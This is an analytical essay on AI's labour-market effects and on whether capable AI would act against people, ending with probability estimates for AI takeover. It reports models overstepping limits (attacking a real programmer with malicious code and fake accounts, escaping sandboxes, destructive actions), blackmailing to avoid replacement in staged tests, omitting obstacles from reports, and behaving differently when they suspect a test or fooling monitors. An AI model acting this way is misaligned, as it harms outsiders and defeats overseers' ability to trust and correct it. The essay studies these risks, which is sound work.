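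AI may not have caused all of the doubling in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and reached about 1.5 times its old level at the level of AI use typical by April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at the same time. Better AI models could have caused it, but so could anything else that changed at the company in early 2026. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the effect of starting to use AI, and both could be due to chance.

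The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It set no limit on spending, and the gains were mostly in newer code. By April 2026 it was paying $856 per developer per month for its main coding tool, up from $42 nine months earlier. That is about $10,000 a year, still much less than another engineer would cost.

Customers don't pay for code changes, however. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the current year might have been using it privately. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their average output had multiplied as follows:

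| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, so extra code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. They also found that more new apps appeared in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

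Narayanan's explanation in *What will be left for us to work on?* is that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. If so, by Amdahl's law, even instant coding would let a team finish only 1.5 times as much work, and a 30% rise in releases is within that limit. The limit will hold only while AI can't do the other two thirds.

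### Whether they employ fewer people

The Census Bureau has asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers had been similar two years earlier. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment over the past three years. They expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

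The Census survey shows some early signs of substitution. About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had taken over a task that an employee used to do. Among those firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Since only about a fifth of all firms used AI, even the higher share amounts to about one firm in 700.

Changes in employment seem to be linked more to how a firm uses AI than to whether it does. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed the same survey and found that employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into their business functions and invested in their operations to support it. Once they accounted for these deeper uses, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not associated with falling employment. This is what one would expect as adoption deepens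 if the displacement argument is right. But firms in trouble may both automate and cut staff, so the association doesn't show that AI caused the cuts.

Questions about job cuts can also miss ways AI may be reducing employment. A firm that doesn't replace someone who leaves may not attribute this to AI, and a start-up that runs with five people instead of 20 has no cut to report. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The estimate compares about 31.9 million actual jobs with the 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say the gap comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. RAISE US has an interest in the subject because its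 purpose is to prepare workers for automation, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

It is hard to say how many of these jobs are missing because of AI. People can ask a company why it laid off workers, but a job it never advertised leaves no record. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing is also evidence against AI as the main cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but in September 2023 only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau they were using AI to produce goods or services. AI could have made the decline worse later, but it is unlikely to have started it.

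Payroll records give better evidence because they let researchers compare similar workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. By June 2026 the gap for young workers had reached 19%. The researchers controlled for shocks to whole firms, so a general hiring freeze shouldn't explain the gap. The gap remained when they excluded technology companies, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

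Graduates' experience is consistent with this. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each college major's exposure to AI from the jobs its graduates usually took. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

LinkedIn profiles, however, suggest that graduates were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates from the class of 2021 onward, and the gap had opened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the problem to low hiring throughout the economy. That hurts young people most because older workers are more likely to have jobs already. It doesn't explain why exposed young workers did worse than other young workers, but the gap's early start suggests that something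 besides AI contributed. AI is probably reducing the hiring of beginners for some kinds of office work, though nobody can yet measure well by how much. There is little sign that it is reducing the hiring of experienced workers.

### Engineers, radiologists and translators

Narayanan's favourite examples are professions that AI seemed likely to have eliminated by now. About a decade ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct in five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically. Nearly ten years ago AI could already translate almost as well as people, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Whenever Narayanan and Kapoor looked into a company that had blamed layoffs of software engineers on AI, they found that it was under financial pressure.

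The number of workers a profession needs is the amount of work people want done divided by how much each worker can do. Suppose AI makes software engineers 1.5 times as productive. If cheaper software leads customers to want twice as much of it, the profession needs a third more engineers, but if they want only 20% more, it needs 20% fewer.

This assumes that each extra piece of work still needs some human effort. If AI can do the whole job, more demand only leads to more use of AI. Narayanan also mentions bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines made it cheaper to open branches. But employment can hold steady for decades under one technology and still fall under the next. US banks later cut many teller jobs as customers moved to online banking and needed branches less.

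A profession can also change in ways that don't show up in its total headcount. There might be as many translators as before, but they might earn less for correcting a machine's drafts. Software engineering could keep its experienced members and take in few beginners, which is roughly the pattern in the payroll data. AI doesn't seem to make beginners useless, since junior and senior engineers had similar gains at the company that ordered a doubling. The company lacked people to review the code, and experience probably matters more for that work.

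### What companies have said and done

In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. Salesforce has said that AI reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service, though it also sells AI agents and so gains from telling people that they work. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive predicted that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the coming years. Rohde (2026) collects several of these statements in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* and grants that they don't prove AI is replacing workers one for one. They do show that managers have begun to use AI to justify smaller staffs.

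Some employers have reversed plans to replace people with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later it was recruiting people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that concentrating on cost had lowered quality. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that followed the introduction of a voice bot, because it still needed the staff. These cases show that managers can overestimate AI and that customers and unions can make them change course. However, both systems were worse than the people they replaced in ways that someone quickly noticed, so the reversals are much weaker evidence of what employers will do with systems that are only slightly worse than people, or better.

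### What firms let AI decide

The software company in the study by He and colleagues also provides some of the clearest evidence of people handing decisions to AI. A colleague normally has to review a change before it goes into a company's software. Over the study period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes on its own.

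People were looking at more than twice as many changes as before, but the total had roughly tripled. AI now wrote about 90% of the changes, and the number of reviewers had grown only by half. People lost much of their influence over the code because they couldn't keep up, and nobody first had to show that AI was the better judge. This is close to how Kulveit and colleagues expect gradual disempowerment to happen, though on a very small scale. Quality didn't drop suddenly, but the researchers warn that their measures could miss slower harm, such as code that nobody understands.

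A bad code change is usually easy to undo, and there is less evidence about decisions that matter more. The Census survey covers which tasks AI performs but not whether anyone has to approve the result. Governments have let machines make decisions without much checking. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, a computer averaged people's annual incomes to work out whether they had received too much in benefits, and the government demanded repayment with little human review. The method was unlawful, and the government refunded hundreds of millions of dollars. The program was far simpler than modern AI, so the case is evidence that a government may delegate decisions to save work even when the machine is bad at them. It is also evidence that people can take the decisions back, at least while people still serve as judges and ministers.

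Narayanan thinks an AI agent can currently be general-purpose, work automatically, or handle high-stakes tasks, but not all three. Some companies that rushed to automate have already run into this limit, for example when an agent deleted data they needed. If Narayanan is right, firms that remove human approval from important work will have expensive accidents and then restore it.

### Whether trouble matters as well as pay

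Managers mostly talk about AI's cost and speed, and it is hard to find cases where they chose it simply because people are a nuisance to employ. The best evidence concerns graduates. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, says employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon, so they see no reason to invest in hiring and training graduates now.

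An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose recruiting and training a graduate costs $30,000. That works out at $6,000 a year if the firm expects to need them for five years, but $15,000 a year if it expects AI to take over in two. The graduate becomes much less attractive to hire, even though their pay hasn't changed and AI can't yet do the job. This could explain why beginners are suffering first, since the firm has already paid these costs for its experienced staff.

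Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less. Transaction costs could explain this if they were high enough that even a cheap worker wasn't worth hiring. But firms are reluctant to cut starting salaries for many other reasons, so the finding only weakly supports that explanation. Shopify's rule is a different kind of evidence, because it makes hiring a person more trouble than using AI, whatever the person would cost. Difficulty finding workers also matters. Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that industrial AI could help manufacturers with more than 400,000 unfilled jobs, though Siemens would profit if manufacturers agreed.

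AI also causes employers trouble. The software company took ten months to reach its target, and most of each developer's gain came with continued use. The 64% of firms that changed nothing to use AI found it easy to adopt, but they were probably not using it to replace anyone. On this evidence, the trouble of employing people is a real motive for not hiring them, but it is still hard to distinguish from the motive of saving money.

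### Evidence to look for in the next few years

The next upturn in hiring will help show whether AI is why firms are hiring fewer graduates for exposed jobs. If firms resume that hiring while using more AI than ever, most of the decline probably had other causes. If hiring recovers in other jobs but not in these, AI becomes the most likely explanation. The displacement argument also depends on the losses spreading to experienced workers. It would be much stronger if their employment began to fall in the occupations where firms use AI most deeply, and if the share of firms reporting job cuts rose well above 2%. If deep use of AI became common and employment in those occupations kept growing, that would be strong evidence against the argument's first stage.

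Researchers could separate the effect of pay from that of the trouble of employing people by comparing jobs that pay the same but differ in how hard it is to hire and dismiss workers, for instance before and after a change in employment law. If AI replaces people faster where employing them is more trouble, Carlini and Duvenaud are right to emphasise that trouble. If only pay matters, cheap AI could still displace people, but workers could compete for longer by accepting lower pay.

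Cases where AI makes a serious mistake will be the most informative about whether it is replacing people in making decisions. A firm might respond by giving the final decision back to a person who has time to consider it, as Narayanan would expect, or by buying a better AI reviewer.

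## Whether highly capable AI would act against people

The takeover argument needs AI that works against people and resists their attempts to correct it. The case for expecting this used to be almost entirely theoretical, but researchers now have several years of observations of real systems. Those observations might support any of three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour that developers intend.
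2. Some systems pursue unintended goals across many different situations.
3. Such goals would lead a sufficiently capable system to disempower people.

If a model lies in one test in a hundred, that is evidence that training is unreliable. The lies are evidence of an unintended goal only if they serve some common purpose, and even then, power over people might not help the system achieve it.

### An attack on a real programmer

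In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack. The task, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

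Nine runs in 43 is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate on this task could be from about 11% to 35%. Other models did much better. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people in ten. If Anthropic's nine are among those ten, only one of the other 79 runs included such an action. AISI also accepted that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

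Anthropic's tests before release had given little warning. The company had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable in behaviour to an earlier model, Opus 4.8, and in June Anthropic (2026) described the risk from its misalignment as "very low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Their behavior was more excusable in these cases, because the testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected them to the internet. Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes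 about its tests of each new model, so it knew about them but had not managed to remove them.

This is enough to show that training is unreliable. It also weakens Barnett's objection to Dung, because that objection relied on evidence that real systems had behaved well.

### What a staged test can show

Until 2026 the best-known examples of misbehaviour came from invented situations. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company. A model would read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Linch cites such tests as evidence that almost all leading models would try blackmail in many situations to avoid being shut down.

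Critics rightly called the scenario contrived. The researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and a reader who finds an affair and a threat of replacement in the same inbox can guess that blackmail comes next. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might have been continuing that plot rather than acting to avoid replacement.

How often a model blackmails people in real use depends on how often it faces situations that could lead to blackmail, as well as on what it does in them. If a model blackmails people in 80% of such situations, but only one task in ten million is like this, there will be on average one case of blackmail in every 12.5 million tasks. A staged test measures the 80% but not the one in ten million. A single case of blackmail in a test can still refute a claim that training has made blackmail impossible. To learn why the model did it, researchers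 have to change the details of the test, for instance by removing the threat of replacement and seeing whether the blackmail stops.

The AISI incident answers part of the objection, because the programmer was real, although Mythos 5 often reasoned that he wasn't. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. They found that the model frequently concluded, for reasons that didn't hold up, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

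A model that treats real people as characters in a game can hurt them even if it believes they aren't real, so its belief that it was only being tested is little reassurance. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The critics are still right about how often such incidents happen. AISI had asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards, which few customers can do. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests, training and other internal work, and reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of those four, so the count may be incomplete, but incidents this serious were clearly very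 rare.

### Whether the models are getting better

Newer models overstep much less often in tests designed to tempt them:

| What the model did | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Took destructive actions | 25% (two generations before Claude Mythos Preview) | 0.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% (Claude Mythos 5) | 3.3% (Claude Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
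| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. The sandbox figures are Anthropic's, from the November 2026 release covered by Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The figures for destructive actions come from hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. The last row comes from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards it uses in its products.

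An optimist can reasonably expect the rate to keep falling. It dropped from 39% to about 3% in only a few months, and every company has a commercial reason to fix the fault because customers don't want an agent that strays from its task to attack strangers. However, the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is two scenarios in a thousand, which is too small to show whether the rate is still falling.

The improvement hasn't been steady either. Mythos Preview had an excellent result of 0.8% in April, but its successor, Mythos 5, attacked the programmer in July. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero also needs careful interpretation. OpenAI built that test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so it tests for a kind of failure the company already knew about. Even zero failures in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. In a September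 addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

Commercial pressure is best at correcting failures that customers notice. In November OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A customer who gets a confident report based on half the data may never find out, and so may never complain. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

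### When a model suspects a test

Falling rates are less reassuring if models behave well because they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI are weakening. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of scenarios and never oversteps in those. If it oversteps in 3.1% of all scenarios, it must overstep in about 78% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. This is an extreme case, and the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so the 78% is not an estimate of how any model behaves. It shows that a model with a low overall rate can still overstep often when it suspects nothing, if suspicion is common and changes what the model does.

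A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted only cases where awareness of a test seemed to affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. If the model always behaved well in those 43%, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 5.4% in the rest, which would be worrying but far below 78%.

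cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. In the blackmail tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was a test. In AISI's hacking test, the belief that nobody real was involved went along with attacks. A model that thinks someone is grading its morals has a reason to behave, whereas a model that thinks it is playing a hacking game may see no reason to hold back. Suspicion could therefore make some test results look too good and others too bad.

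XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. Researchers could find out more by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspecting a test and seeing whether the model then behaves worse.

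Outside testers have already lost confidence in some results. According to Transformer, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that because of the model's awareness of being tested, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" either way. That seems right about those tests. It also means that good behaviour by a model that suspects a test isn't evidence of a hidden plan. Companies will have to rely more on what models do in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test but failures do more harm.

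### Why rare failures could matter more

The failures that companies see in ordinary use are very rare. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found bad behaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would encounter less than one incident every two or three years. But an agent that works alone may produce thousands of completions on a single project. If each completion had an independent one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, an agent that produced 10,000 would have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

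Most such failures would be harmless, and people could undo many of the rest. But the number of failures depends on how much work people give to AI as well as on the failure rate. If the rate falls to a tenth while people hand over 30 times as many tasks, there will be three times as many failures. The agents may also have more access by then. This is why Anthropic could describe Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its riskiest, as hugobowne reports in *Section 4a*.

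Thousands of agents that each make an occasional unrelated mistake still wouldn't amount to a takeover, because they aren't working together. The greater danger is that copies of one model have the same faults and may all fail in the same way in the same unfamiliar situation. Linch expects such situations to become more common as AI does more kinds of work, and fixes for known failures may not help with them.

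People will also need to notice the failures. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that this is getting harder, in some respects faster than AISI had expected. One common safeguard is a monitor, another AI system that reads the agent's written reasoning. The monitor may accept a plausible but false excuse in that reasoning, and Mythos 5's reasoning often contained one.

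### A bad habit or a goal

In these incidents, models from more than one company, including at least two generations of Claude, harmed or deceived outsiders to finish a task. This tendency was unintended and appeared in different tests, although most of the serious examples come from hacking exercises. Whether it amounts to an unintended goal depends on what "goal" means.

In a weak sense, Mythos 5 had the goal of finishing its task by almost any means. That goal ends when the task does. A copy trying to win a hacking contest and a copy trying to pay invoices might both cut corners, but they have different goals and so no reason to help each other. The takeover argument is much stronger if systems have goals in a more demanding sense and pursue the same result whatever their users ask for, because copies of such a model would have a reason to cooperate.

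There is little evidence of such goals. Anthropic found that the misbehaviour its monitoring caught served the user's task rather than an independent goal. It also found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-running strategic deception. According to hugobowne, Anthropic didn't find coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview either, though an early review of that model had missed its worst behaviour.

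A model that hid a goal well would produce the same findings, so Anthropic also needs reasons to think that no such model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

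Combining the arguments is reasonable if they are independent, since four moderately good arguments can together make a very good case. But they may share a weakness. If models recognise tests and adapt to them, Anthropic's confidence in both its earlier and current models could be too high for the same reason. The company lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, arguing that the expected harm is low but not that such misalignment is unlikely.

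The evidence therefore supports the claim about goals only in the weak sense. Some systems overvalue finishing the task, in a range of situations and against their developers' wishes, but nobody has shown that a leading model has a lasting aim of its own.

### From overstepping to disempowerment

None of these models tried to gain lasting power over anyone. Mythos 5 deceived a programmer because he could help it get a piece of data. This follows the pattern in the takeover argument, in which people suffer because they are useful or in the way. But people who cheat on their taxes usually won't commit murder to avoid paying them, and a model that will deceive one stranger to win a contest might likewise refuse to do anything much worse.

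Järviniemi and colleagues' results make what models say about morality, such as the refusal by GPT-4o that Thorstad cited, less reassuring. A model, like a person, can know that an action is wrong and still do it. Mythos 5 could also recognise, when asked, that an attack would harm real people, but it frequently attacked anyway.

Researchers could test whether models take harmful shortcuts less often as the harm grows. They would give a model the same task many times and vary only how badly the shortcut would hurt someone. If a model often tells small lies but almost never takes a shortcut that would seriously injure someone, its disregard for others has limits, and the step to disempowering people looks large. If the rate hardly changes, the step looks smaller. The test would have to be realistic enough that the model didn't treat the victims as imaginary.

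The absence of any attempt to take control is weak evidence about more capable systems, because a system that would certainly fail has no reason to try, whatever its goals. Company assessments don't settle the matter either. Anthropic changed its description of the risk from "very low" to "low" over the summer of 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's safety decisions, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that "low" was right for Mythos 5.2. Both judgements are about present models. In April the company had corrected parts of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to make clear that they covered only failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not every alignment risk that future models might bring.

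The claim that unintended goals would extend to disempowering people therefore still rests on theory. The incidents make one of its assumptions more believable by showing that a capable model can recognize that it is harming people and continue. They don't show that any model would have the goal of controlling people, or would keep that goal after finishing its task.

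## How the steps combine into a probability

Observations of current models can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, so people who want a number have to estimate one. The usual method is to judge how likely each step of the argument is if the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 50% chance of heavy rain tomorrow, a 40% chance that the river floods if it rains, and a 10% chance that a flood reaches the town. The chance of all three is 2%.

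### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith applied this method to AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what would follow from gaining power over people. He gave these probabilities for events by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier premises are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
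2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
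6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

The two figures of 40% lower the total the most. Carlsmith thought training might remove many tendencies to seek power, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems unless a system was actively hiding them. He also saw a very big difference between the end of human control and $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might respond well to a disaster of that size.

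When he put low and high estimates into the calculation, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote AI 2027, had also reviewed it.

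| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% |

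The superforecasters' figure for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their figures for the individual premises. Each figure combines many people's answers, and multiplying the combined answers needn't give the same result as combining each person's overall probability.

They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their figures imply a 42% chance that such AI will be feasible, that there will be strong incentives to build it, and that safe versions will be much harder to build, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. But they gave this situation only a 0.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. They differed most on whether serious damage would grow into disempowerment. If Carlsmith adopted their 5% for that premise and changed nothing else, his total would fall to 0.6%.

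Rapid progress in AI therefore does little by itself to bring the two sides together. If everyone became certain that such systems were feasible and that companies had strong incentives to build them, Carlsmith's 5% would rise to 10%, but the superforecasters' 0.2% would rise only to 0.3%. Progress could still matter by shortening the time researchers have to learn how to make dangerous systems safe, since Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of alignment allowed for 50 years of research.

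The superforecasters' 40% for the last premise is also surprisingly low. Someone might give that figure if they thought the AI systems would create a good future of their own, perhaps because the systems would be conscious and happy or would share some human values. Carlsmith considers this possibility but doubts that intelligent systems would come to share good aims just because those aims are right.

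Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to defer to them on questions about the distant future, where nobody has much of a track record.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

A sceptic can point out that adding a step to a story can never make the whole story more probable, and usually makes it less so. Ten steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only a 35% chance of all happening. But a detailed story is easier to imagine than a vague one, so it may seem more probable. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and*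 that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability, though its scenario couldn't happen unless relations broke off.

Something similar may have happened in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes. The survey asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others only about cases where people's inability to control AI was the cause, and their median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, but mentioning a particular cause may help people picture the outcome.

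Splitting a forecast into steps is a good defence against this mistake because it forces people to notice how much has to happen, but it doesn't remove the problem completely. Carlsmith admits that his whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of this kind are usually wrong. He also says that the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with most are heavily selected for being worried about it.

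### Why a long list of steps can mislead in the other direction

People are often reluctant to say they are 95% or 99% sure of anything. If someone gives every step 80% when the evidence justifies 95%, they will get 26% instead of 74% for a six-step argument, and 1% instead of 36% for a 20-step argument. They could make almost any prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, which is still about 5%. This check is weak because he already knew the original answer and deliberately kept the figures consistent. A better test would give the long version to some people and the short version to others, then compare their final probabilities.

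Lifland and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object to listing the steps to disaster at all. They think that if humanity has to get many things right, listing the steps to safety would be more natural. Lifland compares this to a board game in which players identify a winning position and then ask how likely they are to reach it. For AI, the winning position would be one in which nobody was still likely to release a system that could disempower humanity. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's premises may imagine one company's system and forget how many other developers also have to succeed.

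Suppose 20 developers can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of it disastrously. If these failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. But the developers may all rely on the same safety methods. In the extreme case, where either every developer loses control or none does, the chance is only 5%.

Carlsmith replied that a truly good future depends on much besides misaligned AI, such as how people use AI that obeys them, so estimating its probability would be a far larger project. He agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a state where nobody releases a dangerous system. That seems a fair compromise, because which kind of list is right depends on whether one success would protect everyone or one failure would ruin everyone. If the first developer of very powerful AI could use it to stop other systems from doing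 harm, a single success might be enough. If dangerous systems became cheap and defences stayed weak, everyone would have to succeed.

### Shared causes and separate routes

Steps in an argument may also be true or false for the same reasons. Suppose that four premises each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 6%. But suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is hard to control and governments are slow to respond, so each premise has an 80% chance. In the other, the reverse is true and each has a 20% chance. Each premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all four are true is now

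½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.21

or 21%, more than three times as high. Learning that one premise is true suggests that we live in the dangerous kind of world, and so makes the others more likely.

This is a good objection to multiplying separately estimated steps, but it doesn't affect estimates that are already conditional, as Carlsmith's are. In this example, someone who estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true would give 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, and could simply multiply them to get 21%. It is still hard to imagine vividly enough that the first four premises have come true, with over $1 trillion of damage already done, and to judge the fifth from there. Carlsmith lists this difficulty among the possible biases in his method.

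A single chain of steps also leaves out other ways that the same outcome could happen. If one route to catastrophe has a 5% chance and an independent route has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

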